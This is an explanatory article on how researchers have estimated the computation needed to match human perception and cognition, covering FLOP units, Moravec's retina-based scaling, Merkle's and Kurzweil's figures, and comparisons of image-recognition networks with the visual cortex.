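# How much computation human perception and cognition require: the estimates and the assumptions behind them

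## What is being estimated, and in what units

The computational requirements of human perception and cognition are the amount of computing power a machine would need to see, hear, reason and act as well as a person does. Nobody can measure this directly in the brain, so researchers have inferred it from anatomy, from machines that already do part of the brain's work, and from physics. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second. These differ partly because researchers disagree about the brain and partly because they meant to estimate different things. Carlsmith worked hard to separate these two causes in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for which he consulted more than thirty experts.

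### Units

The figures are too large to write out conveniently, so papers give them as powers of ten. For example, 10^15 is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros, and 4 × 10^17 is a 4 followed by seventeen zeros. Adding one to the exponent multiplies the number by ten, an increase of one order of magnitude. Numbers written this way look closer together than they are. The number 10^17 is ten thousand times 10^13, the same ratio as a hundred kilometres to ten metres.

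The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored as significant digits and an exponent. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), which many writers call "FLOPS", measures a rate. A V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s, or almost 10^19 FLOP in a day at full speed. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer with a budget of about $1 billion, reaches about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

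The work this unit represents varies, because floating-point numbers come in different lengths and shorter ones take less energy to multiply. Scientific computing commonly uses 64 bits per number, while AI chips now go down to four, which can distinguish only sixteen values. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026), a preprint on how much machine cognition a civilisation's energy could support, estimates that each halving of length allows two to four times as many operations per joule. It also gives about 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s for one of Nvidia's 2026 Rubin accelerators, but that figure is for four-bit arithmetic and counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. Comparing it with the V100's 10^14 without mentioning precision overstates the progress between the two chips.

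Older estimates often use MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction may add two numbers, fetch a number from memory, or jump to another line of the program. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom compared MIPS with peak FLOP/s across historical computers in their 2008 roadmap for brain emulation. The logarithms of the two measures correlated at 0.79, and FLOP/s grew nearly in proportion to MIPS, roughly as MIPS to the power 0.89. However, the constant of proportionality varied from machine to machine by at least a factor of a hundred. The roboticist Hans Moravec's figure for the whole brain is 10^8 MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, and the equivalent in FLOP/s could easily be ten times higher or lower.

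"Operations" and "calculations" are even less precisely defined. Robert Freitas in 1996 and Bostrom in 1998 both multiplied the number of neurons by connections per neuron and signals per second. Freitas got 10^14 signals a second, treated each as one bit, and divided by 64, the word length of the large computers of his day, to get about 10^12 FLOP/s. Bostrom assigned five bits to each signal and counted every bit as an operation, which gave 10^17 operations a second. Their estimates of the brain's total signals per second differed by a factor of 500, and their methods of converting signals to operations added another factor of about 300. When Carlsmith restates Moravec's figures, he takes one calculation as roughly one FLOP, which is a convention rather than a measurement.

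An operation is whatever step from input to output an analyst chooses to treat as basic. Far more ion channels (pores in the cell membrane) open and close in the brain each second than signals pass between cells, so counting channel openings gives a much larger number than counting signals. Neither count is the single correct number of operations in the brain. A figure in FLOP/s estimates how many floating-point operations per second a computer would need to do the same job as the brain, and doesn't imply that neurons do floating-point arithmetic.

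### Running a system and training it

Run-time compute is the rate of computation, in FLOP/s, that a finished system needs to operate. Training compute is the total, in FLOP, that its developers use to produce it by machine learning, the automatic adjustment of a program's internal numbers using examples. ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more, according to figures that Carlsmith takes from Danny Hernandez and Dario Amodei. A V100 running at its theoretical peak could classify ten thousand pictures a second with the finished network but would need more than a day to train it.

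Training takes so much computation because it consists largely of running the system repeatedly. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played about five million games against itself during training. Estimates for the brain cover the computation per second that a system with an adult's abilities would need to run, and exclude the computation needed to produce such a system. Forecasters who want to estimate training computation have to add further assumptions.

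### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, the cells that specialise in signalling, and about as many cells of other kinds. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and one long fibre, the axon, that carries signals away. The axon divides at its far end, and its tips meet other neurons at junctions called synapses. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020) puts the number of synapses at roughly 10^14 to 10^15, or about 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron.

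Neurons signal both electrically and chemically. Pumps in the cell membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms inside the neuron different from those outside, which produces a voltage across the membrane, typically around −70 millivolts at rest. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. If it reaches a threshold, around −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open and the voltage jumps briefly. This jump, called a spike or action potential, travels down the axon to the synapses, where it can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters. These cross a narrow gap and slightly change the voltage of the next neuron.

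A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse. Modellers commonly summarise its expected effect on the receiving neuron as a single number, the synaptic weight, which is positive if the synapse makes the neuron more likely to fire and negative if it makes it less likely. In the simplest model, each synaptic event adds the weight to a running total, which counts as one FLOP. Weights change with experience, and neuroscientists think much of learning consists of these changes. The brain also has other channels of communication, including chemicals that diffuse through whole regions and direct electrical contacts between cells. Researchers disagree about how far a model must include them.

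Nervous systems as a whole are poorly understood, which affects every estimate. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote in 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Better recordings may not be enough to solve this. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscientific methods to a simulated 6502, a simple microprocessor in which they could observe and alter everything. They found interesting structure in the data but could not work out from it how the chip processes information.

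### Enough, the least possible, and "equivalent"

This literature mixes three different questions: how much computation would be enough to do what the brain does, what is the least that would be enough, and how much computation the brain is equivalent to.

Carlsmith asks what computational budget would be sufficient, meaning that for any task a human brain can perform, some program could perform it within that budget, whether or not the machine is conscious. He defines a task as a specified relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and returning working code within an hour, or reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and returning a competent review within a week.

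He uses a bridge to explain the difference between a sufficient amount and the minimum. Someone wants to build a bridge across a river and wonders whether she has enough bricks. Only one such bridge exists, so she studies it. If it is made of brick, she can count the bricks, and if it is made of steel, she can try to work out how many bricks could replace the steel. If she arrives at 100,000, she knows that 100,000 bricks are enough, but not how far below that the minimum might be, because she has studied only one bridge.

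The brain may use far more computation than a task requires. A person who multiplies two 32-bit numbers in her head uses a great many spikes, while a computer needs one FLOP. But evolution did not shape the brain for multiplication, and the brain less obviously wastes much when it recognises a predator. Paul Christiano, one of the advisers Carlsmith consulted, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible and use most of its resources. If he is right, an estimate of the brain's computation is also a fair guide to the minimum needed. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim, and without it the estimates give only an upper bound on that minimum.

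The number of FLOP/s equivalent to the brain is undefined until someone says what the equivalence is for, just as a steel bridge has no equivalent number of bricks until someone says what the bricks are for. Carlsmith considers several ways to specify this. One is to ask for the lowest FLOP/s that would perform the brain's tasks by any means, which is the minimum again. Another is to require that the machine work the way the brain does, but then the answer depends on which resemblances count. For example, a simulation that plays *Donkey Kong* "the way the 6502 does" could copy every transistor in that chip, every logic gate, or only the larger blocks that add numbers, and each choice requires a different number of FLOP/s. Applied to a V100, the transistor-level standard would give a figure far above the 10^14 FLOP/s that the chip actually performs, which suggests that it measures the work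 of imitating the chip more than the chip's power.

A third definition is the computation that the first human-built system with these abilities will use. This is the most useful figure for a forecaster, but estimating it requires predicting the course of AI research. A fourth is the computation that an ideally skilled programmer could get out of the device. For a V100 this gives 10^14 FLOP/s, as it should. For a brain, one must first say whether programming it means teaching the person or altering the cells directly. I don't think any of these definitions is wrong, but a statement that the brain runs at 10^16 FLOP/s is incomplete until its author picks one. Sharma uses that figure as one "brain-equivalent", but offers it as a rough yardstick and not as a claim about minds.

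### What a figure in FLOP/s leaves out

A computer has to store numbers and move them to its arithmetic units fast enough, as well as do the arithmetic. The V100 can perform about 10^14 operations a second but can fetch only about 10^12 bytes a second from its memory, so it must do about a hundred operations per byte fetched to use its full arithmetic capacity. A program that fetched one-byte synaptic weights and did one multiplication and one addition with each would use about 2 per cent of that capacity.

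A machine can have enough processing speed to match the brain but too little memory. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough for everything the brain does, ten V100 GPUs would supply it. But if the machine must also store one byte per synapse, by Carlsmith's arithmetic it would need roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s just to hold those bytes. In 2005, Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network of 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors. He lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synaptic weights, so his program regenerated the wiring at every time step, and one second of simulated activity took fifty days.

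Sandberg and Bostrom, by contrast, expected processing speed to be a more serious problem than storage, which they thought would be sufficient sooner. Their Future of Humanity Institute roadmap considered more detailed simulations, which do many calculations per stored number, so the limiting resource depends on the kind of model. They also identified traffic between processors as a major bottleneck for highly connected networks. Their price data suggest a lasting imbalance between memory capacity and speed, since memory per dollar grew tenfold every 4.8 years, while access times took about 19 years to improve by the same factor. Carlsmith's estimates assume adequate memory and bandwidth, so they are not enough to show that a particular computer could do a brain's work.

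An estimate of the required FLOP/s also doesn't show how to create the software. In 2020, the supercomputer Fugaku reached about 400 times 10^15 FLOP/s, but nobody had software to run on it that could do what a person does. The estimate would be the same whether that software was easy or very hard to create.

### Why forecasters wanted the number, and how they get it

Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted an estimate of the brain's computing requirement to predict when human-level machines would arrive. Their method was to plot the growth of affordable computing power over time, draw the brain's requirement as a horizontal line, and read off the year in which the two cross. Both men knew that such a machine would also need software. Moravec still considered computer power "the pacing factor for AI", and Kurzweil devoted a chapter of his 2005 book to software.

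In the data that Sandberg and Bostrom collected, processing power per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years. At that pace, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's requirement shifts the predicted date when computers match the brain by 5.6 years, and the full range of estimates in the AI Impacts catalogue shifts it by about ninety years. More recently, Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague, used the brain estimate as an input to forecasts of training compute. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, considers counts of basic operations as one way to estimate how many AI systems with mind-like traits may come to exist, and warns that this approach requires some understanding of what the different numbers mean.

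Carlsmith groups the ways of estimating the brain's computation into four methods. The mechanistic method estimates the computation needed to model the brain's cells and synapses in enough detail to reproduce what the brain does. The limit method calculates an upper bound from the brain's energy use and the physics of erasing information. The communication method estimates computation from the amount of signal traffic in the brain. The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a machine can already do, such as the retina. Researchers measure how much computation the machine uses for that job, then scale up to the whole brain.

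## Scaling up from the retina and other sensory circuits

The best-known use of the functional method starts with the retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina turns light into electrical signals, processes them, and sends the results along the optic nerve to the brain. Its position makes it easy to study in living animals, and neuroscientists understand its function better than that of most other neural tissue. Hans Moravec also had a professional reason to choose it, because he built robots that see and knew how much computation a computer needs to do work like the retina's.

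### Moravec's calculation

A human retina contains about 100 million neurons. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through several kinds of intermediate cell to the ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. There are about a million of these fibres. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, treats each fibre as reporting on one small patch of the image, where it signals either a difference in brightness between neighbouring points (an edge) or a change in brightness over time (motion). He takes the retina to process about ten images a second, and he puts the cost of finding one edge or one motion in comparable video at about 100 computer instructions. The rest is multiplication:

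- 1,000,000 detections per image × 100 instructions per detection = 10^8 instructions per image.
- 10^8 instructions per image × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS, for the retina.
- 10^9 instructions per second × 100,000 (the volume of the brain divided by that of the retina) = 10^14 instructions per second, or 10^8 MIPS, for the brain.

Spread over 100 billion neurons, this comes to 1,000 instructions per neuron per second. *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), the matching chapter of his book *Robot*, concedes that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire a thousand precisely timed spikes per second. Moravec's figure is for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, without imitating the individual cells. Such programs existed for detecting edges and motion, and he assumed that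 someone could write them for the rest of the brain.

Besides a comparison with the chess computer Deep Blue, he offered a check based on memory. If each of the brain's 10^14 synapses stores one byte, the brain holds 10^8 megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, the ratio computers have had throughout their history. This is weak support, because the byte per synapse is a guess, the number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of ten, and there is no obvious reason for a brain to have the same ratio as a commercial computer.

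### The estimate and its forecasts, 1976 to 2008

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, traces the idea to the early 1970s, when even simple stereo vision (judging depth from two views) ran far too slowly on his laboratory's PDP-10, a mainframe that executed about a million instructions a second. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he compared that machine with the whole human visual system. He assumed that the visual cortex works as intensively as the retina and is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operation to an image (such as subtracting the local average brightness). At ten images a second, the visual system would perform 10,000 such operations a second, each on a million points. The PDP-10 needed at least ten seconds to apply one operation to a picture of 256 by 256 points, or about 160 seconds for a million points,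 so matching the visual system would take 1.6 million PDP-10s. Moravec cut this to 100,000 because a general-purpose computer doesn't have to apply every operation to every part of a picture.

Ten seconds on a machine of that speed comes to about 150 instructions per point, close to the 100 he used two decades later. His estimate of the computation needed for one simple visual operation hardly changed between 1976 and 1998, but he scaled it up differently.

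John McCarthy, the AI pioneer who was Moravec's adviser, doubted in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) that the ideas of the day would guarantee human-level vision even with a billion times more computing power. He thought that existing computers might reach human-level intelligence if someone programmed them well enough. By Moravec's figures, a thousand operations at 160 seconds each would take 160,000 seconds, or about two days, for one picture of a million points. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy argued that if brute force could solve vision, Moravec should have been able to demonstrate it, slowly, on a single picture.

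This is a good objection to the claim that only speed was missing, since a slow machine can run the same program as a fast one if it has enough memory. It is weaker against Moravec's other claim, that fast machines help people find the program. A researcher who waits two days for each picture can't try many ideas, and McCarthy himself conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include the millionfold increase in power.

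In the mid-1980s Moravec redid the calculation for his book *Mind Children* (1988), this time starting from the retina's known function. He estimated 10^9 operations a second for the retina, scaled up by the number of neurons, and got 10^13 for the brain. For *Robot* he kept the same estimate for the retina but scaled by volume, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised the total to 10^14.

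He attached a date to each version, and the kind of machine he had in mind changed along with the date.

| Forecast made | Requirement | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | about a million PDP-10s | a million dollars' worth of processors | about 1986 |
| 1988 | 10^13 instructions per second | a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10^14 instructions per second | a $1,000 computer | the 2020s |
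| 2008 | 10^14 instructions per second | a personal computer | 20 or 30 years later |

The last row comes from his article in Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), where he also predicts robots with human intellectual abilities by 2040. He estimated that a typical personal computer of 2008 was at least 10,000 times too slow. At the 1990s pace, when computing power per dollar doubled every year, computers would have closed the gap in about 13 years. His "20 or 30 years" fits a doubling time of eighteen months to two years, the pace of earlier decades.

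Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, thought Moravec had lengthened the forecast because he believed cost reductions had slowed since 1990. She knew of no evidence of a slowdown and found that 2015 prices fit his earlier graph. She converted his 10^8 MIPS to about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s and calculated that this much computing cost about $3 an hour. She concluded that if Moravec's figure was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun. By 2020 a single V100 roughly matched Moravec's figure for the brain, so the hardware arrived about when the 1998 paper had forecast, though at ten times the price he had named. We still can't tell whether his estimate was right, because the missing piece may be software.

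### What the retina computes

The 1,000 MIPS figure is based on the assumptions that the retina only finds edges and motion, that it does so ten times a second, and that each detection takes 100 instructions. The first two leave out the special operators in the eye that, according to the 1976 essay, detect flicker faster than ten images a second. As for the third, Moravec wrote in Scientific American that efficient software needs "at least" 100 instructions per detection. That makes 1,000 MIPS a minimum for this method, but he scaled it up as if it were the expected requirement.

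The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made the same kind of estimate in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989). He described the typical ganglion cell as performing a "center surround" computation, which compares the light at the centre of the cell's patch with the light in the ring around it. He assumed that this takes about 100 additions and that the cell repeats it about 100 times a second, so a million fibres require 10^10 additions a second. Merkle and Moravec assumed the same number of fibres and the same amount of computation per result, but Merkle's estimate is ten times as high because he assumed that the retina produces results ten times as often.

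Neither figure includes the computation of cells that do something more elaborate. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which Trenholm and colleagues found a network of electrically coupled neurons in the mouse retina that registers the leading edge of a moving object at nearly the same place regardless of the object's speed. A program that only detects motion would not do this. But the neuroscientist Markus Meister told Carlsmith that the retina's computations are fairly well understood and that the core framework is in place, though there is more to learn. If Meister is right, the number of missing functions is probably limited. Engineers do not yet have very good artificial retinas, however, so nobody can use a working device to measure how much computation all of the retina's functions require.

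Researchers can use machine learning instead of writing such a list. Teams led by Niru Maheswaranathan and Eleanor Batty trained neural networks on recordings of ganglion cells to predict the cells' responses to images. Maheswaranathan's team used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image, and Batty's team used a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next. The researchers don't have to decide in advance whether a cell detects edges, motion or something else, because training fits whatever relation between images and responses the recordings contain.

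Networks of this kind require much more computation than Moravec's edge detector, and Carlsmith lists them among the reasons his main range for the brain could be too low. Moravec's calculation allows 1,000 instructions a second for each ganglion cell. Suppose a network instead performs 100,000 multiplications and 100,000 additions per cell at every time step, with steps of 10 milliseconds, the resolution that Maheswaranathan and colleagues used. Each cell then needs 2 × 10^7 FLOP/s and a million cells need 2 × 10^13, which is 20,000 times Moravec's figure for the retina. Multiplying this by his volume ratio gives 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain.

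An artificial retina would probably need less computation than this. Neighbouring ganglion cells respond to overlapping patches of the image, so a convolutional network can calculate a filter's output once and use it for many cells, and a million cells need not take a million times as much computation as one. The networks also have to meet a stricter standard than Moravec's, because they are built to predict each cell's responses, including any irregularities that make no difference to what the animal sees. An artificial retina would only have to supply the information that the rest of the brain uses.

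But the computation required could also be higher. A network that predicts responses to one set of images may fail on others, for instance when the eye moves from a dim room into sunlight, and one that worked in all conditions might have to be larger. Carlsmith considers the estimates from these networks even weaker evidence than his other estimates from the functional method, though he thinks they deserve more study.

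### Choosing the ratio

Scaling up from the retina to the brain requires a measure of how much larger the brain is, even if the figure for the retina is exact. The obvious measures give very different ratios. In 1998, Moravec put the number of neurons at 10^8 in the retina and 10^11 in the brain, a ratio of 1,000, but the ratio by volume in the same paper is 100,000.

Moravec's estimates work out to 10 instructions a second per neuron for the retina and 1,000 for the whole brain. Scaling by volume therefore assumes that the average neuron in the brain does as much computation as a hundred in the retina. That may be reasonable, since a larger cell has room for more synapses and longer branches. But volume also includes long-distance wiring, blood vessels and supporting cells, and a computer may not need the same amount of computation per gram to imitate all of these.

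Scaling by mass also requires deciding what counts as the retina. In 2008 Moravec described it as half a millimetre thick and about two centimetres across, but counted only the tenth of a millimetre that contains image-processing circuitry. He put the weight of this layer at 0.02 grams, which makes a 1,500-gram brain 75,000 times heavier. A disc of the full thickness would have a volume of about 0.16 cubic centimetres and weigh about 0.16 grams, which would reduce the ratio to roughly 10,000. Leaving out the light-sensing cells makes sense if a camera does their job, but Moravec removed nothing from the brain's 1,500 grams, so he compared only the image-processing part of the retina with the whole brain.

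The same problem affects the neuron count. According to the 2008 article, the retina consists mostly of light-sensing cells. If these cells make up nine tenths of its 10^8 neurons, the ratio of the brain's neurons to the retina's processing neurons is 10,000 rather than 1,000. The totals in the 1988 book happen to imply the same ratio of 10,000.

Merkle also scaled by neurons. He estimated that the brain has 10^10 to 10^12 neurons, which gave a brain-to-retina ratio of 100 to 10,000 and a total of 10^12 to 10^14 operations a second. He noted that this agreed well with Moravec's estimate. They agree partly because Merkle's range is wide and partly because his figure for the retina is ten times higher, which offsets his smaller ratio. The current count of about 86 billion neurons puts his ratio near 1,000 and his total near 10^13.

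The table below applies each ratio to both figures for the retina.

| Basis for the ratio | Brain ÷ retina | Brain total from Moravec's 10^9 | Brain total from Merkle's 10^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons, Merkle's lowest count for the brain | 100 | 10^11 | 10^12 |
| Neurons, Moravec's 1998 counts | 1,000 | 10^12 | 10^13 |
| Neurons, Merkle's highest count for the brain | 10,000 | 10^13 | 10^14 |
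| Mass, full thickness of the retina | about 10,000 | 10^13 | 10^14 |
| Mass, processing layer only | 75,000 | 7.5 × 10^13 | 7.5 × 10^14 |
| Volume, as in Moravec's 1998 paper | 100,000 | 10^14 | 10^15 |

The first row is now only of historical interest because the brain has far more than 10^10 neurons. The other rows still span a factor of a hundred for either retina.

These measures differ widely for the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. According to figures collected by Carlsmith, it has about 69 billion neurons, or 80 per cent of the brain's total, but accounts for only about 10 per cent of the brain's volume and mass and less than 10 per cent of its energy use. Most of its neurons are tiny granule cells, which seem to have comparatively few synapses each. Scaling by neuron count therefore places most of the brain's computation in the cerebellum,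 while scaling by mass places most of it in the cerebral cortex, which makes up about 82 per cent of the brain's mass.

Synapses look like a better basis than either, if the brain computes mainly by passing signals between neurons. The synapse ratio is the neuron ratio multiplied by how many times more synapses an average brain neuron has than a retinal one. With a neuron ratio of 1,000, ten times as many synapses per neuron gives a synapse ratio of 10,000, and a hundred times as many gives Moravec's 100,000. Energy use would also reflect how active the synapses are, because signalling uses a lot of energy. Peter Lennie, whom Carlsmith quotes, estimates that more than half of the neocortex's energy goes to ordinary neural signalling. Energy is a rough guide, however, because the retina also uses energy to sense light, which the rest of the brain does not do.

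### Whether the retina is typical

All the ratios assume that the rest of the brain works like the retina on a larger scale. *Early retirement*, a commentary published by the Foresight Institute, which promotes research on nanotechnology and other advanced technologies, disputes this. It argues that the retina is probably highly optimised for its function, does not learn, and, unlike the brain, does not consist mainly of wiring. It therefore treats Moravec's figure as a reasonable upper bound, divides it by ten to get a lower bound, and guesses that human-level thought needs 10^13 to 10^14 operations a second.

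Two of these differences would lower the estimate, because a gram of brain does less computing than a gram of retina if retinal tissue is unusually efficient or has unusually little wiring. Learning would raise it, because a program that imitates tissue that changes with experience has to calculate the changes as well as the signals. The factor of ten is a guess at the net effect of these differences, and the commentary gives no calculation for it.

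The retina also differs from most of the brain in how its cells communicate. Carlsmith notes that some neurons in early sensory systems release neurotransmitter continuously, in amounts that follow small changes in voltage, instead of sending separate spikes. The circuits used for these estimates may also be unusually easy cases, because researchers can apply the functional method only where they already know what a circuit does, and those circuits may have the simplest jobs. In the locust, for example, one neuron that helps the insect avoid collisions seems to compute logarithms, multiply and add, which a program could do directly. A few such successes are weak evidence about circuits whose function is still unknown. Carlsmith acknowledges this possible bias but suggests that researchers know more about sensory circuits because they can measure and control the inputs and outputs more easily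 than those of circuits deep in the cortex.

Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book gives two estimates based on parts of the brain other than the retina, which help test whether the retina is typical. The first starts from Lloyd Watts, who had built computer models of the brain regions that process sound and estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes about 10^11 calculations a second. Kurzweil assumed that these regions contain at least 0.1 per cent of the brain's neurons, so he multiplied by a thousand and got 10^14 calculations a second for the whole brain. His second estimate used a simulation of a patch of cerebellum with 10^4 neurons, which needed about 10^8 calculations a second, or 10^4 per neuron. At that rate, 10^11 neurons would need 10^15 calculations a second.

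The first result matches Moravec's total only because the two men used different ratios, so it does not confirm his estimate. Moravec multiplied by 100,000 and Kurzweil by 1,000. Kurzweil's ratio implies that the auditory regions have 10^8 of the brain's 10^11 neurons, which is also the number in the retina, yet Watts's circuits need a hundred times as much computation as Moravec's retina. If both men had scaled by neuron count, the retina would have given 10^12 and the auditory regions 10^14.

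Sound localisation may be unusually demanding. Neurons in the owl's auditory system respond to differences of less than ten microseconds in when a sound reaches each ear, a precision that most of the brain may not need. If so, a brain-wide total based on hearing will be too high. Kurzweil's 0.1 per cent was also a minimum, and a larger share of the neurons would mean a smaller multiplier.

The choice of ratio affects the cerebellar figure in the opposite direction. At 10^4 calculations a second per neuron, the 69 billion neurons of the cerebellum would need about 7 × 10^14. If the cerebellum is a tenth of the brain by volume, scaling by volume gives 7 × 10^15 for the whole brain, seven times Kurzweil's result. His simulation also modelled individual cells, so the computation it needs depends on how much detail its builders chose to include as well as on what the tissue does. For his forecasts,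 Kurzweil used a higher figure than either of his estimates. Grace reports that he took 10^16 calculations a second to be sufficient for a functional emulation of human intelligence.

### The range from one circuit

Estimates scaled up from the retina alone span most of the range between these authors' estimates and extend well beyond it. Moravec's edge detector gives 10^12 instructions a second for the brain with the ratio from his own neuron counts, and 10^14 with his ratio by volume. With the same ratio by volume, Merkle's faster ganglion cells give 10^15 and the hypothetical network gives 2 × 10^18. The highest of these totals is two million times the lowest. The scaling ratio accounts for a factor of 100 and the assumed algorithm for a factor of 20,000.

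## Comparing trained networks with the brain areas that do the same job

Researchers can apply the functional method beyond the retina wherever a trained network does a task roughly as well as people. They count the FLOP the network uses, estimate what fraction of the brain does the same job, and divide:

- brain's requirement = network's run-time compute ÷ fraction of the brain that does the job

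If a network needs 10^10 FLOP/s for a job that occupies a thousandth of the brain, the estimate for the whole brain is 10^13 FLOP/s. The network's run-time compute is measured, but the fraction of the brain is mostly a judgment, since no part of the brain does exactly what any network does.

### The visual cortex

Carlsmith applied the method to the visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes signals from the eyes. His example was EfficientNet-B2, a network that sorts colour photographs into 1,000 categories. On the standard ImageNet test, which counts an answer as correct if any of five labels is right, EfficientNet-B2 scores about 95 per cent, and one person scored 94.9 per cent. The network uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise about ten images a second, so running the network at that speed takes about 10^10 FLOP/s.

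Dario Amodei suggested comparing the networks with V1, the primary visual cortex, which handles the early stages of visual processing. This choice is cautious because a network that names objects probably does some of the work of later areas too, and matching it to a smaller part of the brain raises the estimate for the whole brain. A 1995 estimate gives V1 about 3 × 10^8 neurons, but Carlsmith suspects, based on more recent counts in chimpanzees, that the true number is up to ten times higher. These figures put V1 at between 0.3 and 3 per cent of the brain's roughly 10^11 neurons.

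V1 does much more than help name objects, so the calculation must also allow for its other work. The table shows the total for the brain under different allowances. Each entry is 10^10 FLOP/s divided by V1's share of the brain and by the fraction of V1's work that the network does.

| Part of V1's work that the network does | Brain total if V1 is 0.3% of the brain | Brain total if V1 is 3% of the brain |
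|---|---|---|
| All of it | 3 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^11 |
| A tenth | 3 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^12 |
| A hundredth | 3 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^13 |
| A thousandth | 3 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^14 |

Even with the smaller V1, the estimate would reach 10^17 FLOP/s only if the network did about 1/30,000 of V1's work. Carlsmith considers 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible from modelling neurons and synapses, so 10^17 is the top of his range. He takes the visual cortex as weak evidence that this range isn't much too low.

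The figure of 10^10 FLOP/s is approximate. The chip maker Cerebras has suggested that 50 to 98 per cent of a network's multiplications are wasted because they involve a zero. Hardware that skipped them would cut the figure by a factor of 2 to 50. On the other hand, a typical classifier takes in about 150,000 numbers per picture, while the optic nerve has about a million fibres. The computation such a network needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of its input, so a million numbers would take about seven times as much.

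People also know far more than 1,000 kinds of thing. Biederman put the number of object categories at 30,000, an estimate he considered generous, and people know about 5,000 faces. These extra categories might add little computation, because a network could recognise them from the same edges, curves and textures it already detects. Engineers also keep finding equally accurate classifiers that need less computation, which lowers the estimate for the brain even though the brain has not changed.

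### Evidence that the networks resemble visual cortex

The division only requires that the network perform as well as people, however it works. But how it works helps in choosing the allowance. If its layers compute roughly what V1 and the later visual areas compute, it is doing a large part of their job, and the upper rows of the table are the right ones to use.

In 2014 Yamins and colleagues took a network trained to recognise objects and used its internal activity to predict how neurons fired when monkeys looked at pictures. The network's top layer accounted for 48.5 per cent of the explainable variance (the part of the variation in firing that depends on the picture) in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The layer below accounted for 51.7 per cent in V4, an area that feeds into the inferior temporal cortex. The network predicted the neurons' firing better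 than earlier models built by neuroscientists, even though nobody had trained it to imitate neurons.

Cadena and colleagues found much the same in V1 in 2019. A network trained to classify images accounted for 51.6 per cent of the explainable variance, slightly more than the 49.8 per cent for a network trained directly on the recordings. Another team used a network to design images that made chosen V4 neurons fire more than they naturally do. This is better evidence than a correlation because the team used the network to control the neurons as well as to describe them.

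To explain the resemblance, Yamins and James DiCarlo suggested that a layered network may have only a few efficient ways to learn to recognise objects, so evolution and engineers arrive at similar ones. If so, brains and trained networks should resemble each other on other tasks that both have learned well.

However, half of the explainable variance can be a small share of the total variance. Cadena's team recorded 307 neurons in V1, and the picture explained more than 15 per cent of the variation in firing in only about half of them. In those neurons it explained about 28 per cent on average, so a network that captures half of the explainable variance accounts for only about a seventh of the variation in their firing. Konrad Kording, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith interviewed, doubted that such figures mean much, since a single simple observation about a computer can account for half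 the variance in the activity of its transistors. Better classifiers are also not always better models of the brain, because the link between a network's accuracy and its ability to predict neurons weakens among the most accurate networks.

Some of the unexplained firing is probably noise, but some of it reflects other things the neurons do. In mice, V1 neurons that respond to pictures also carry information about the animal's movements. They respond differently to identical scenes depending on where in a virtual corridor the mouse thinks it is. Human V1 fills in the missing positions of an object that seems to move between two places, and neurons in the visual cortex keep learning while they work. A simple image classifier does none of this. Kate Storrs, who studies vision, told Carlsmith that naming the main object in a picture is a tiny part of what the visual system can do. Seeing also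 involves understanding a space one can move through and the objects in it that one can use.

### Errors that people don't make

A classifier may also perform worse than people at the task it was built for. Barbu and colleagues tested classifiers on ObjectNet, a set of photographs chosen to remove some of the regularities that networks use in other collections. Performance dropped by 40 to 45 per cent. By 2020 a newer network had raised the top-five score on ObjectNet to 80 per cent. Classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, images with small changes that cause large mistakes, such as classifying a school bus as an ostrich. As of 2020, researchers did not know whether people can be misled in a similar way.

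In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues compared people and networks more directly by showing each picture for only a fifth of a second. The networks beat people by more than 5 per cent on images like those in the training set, but people generally did better on distorted images.

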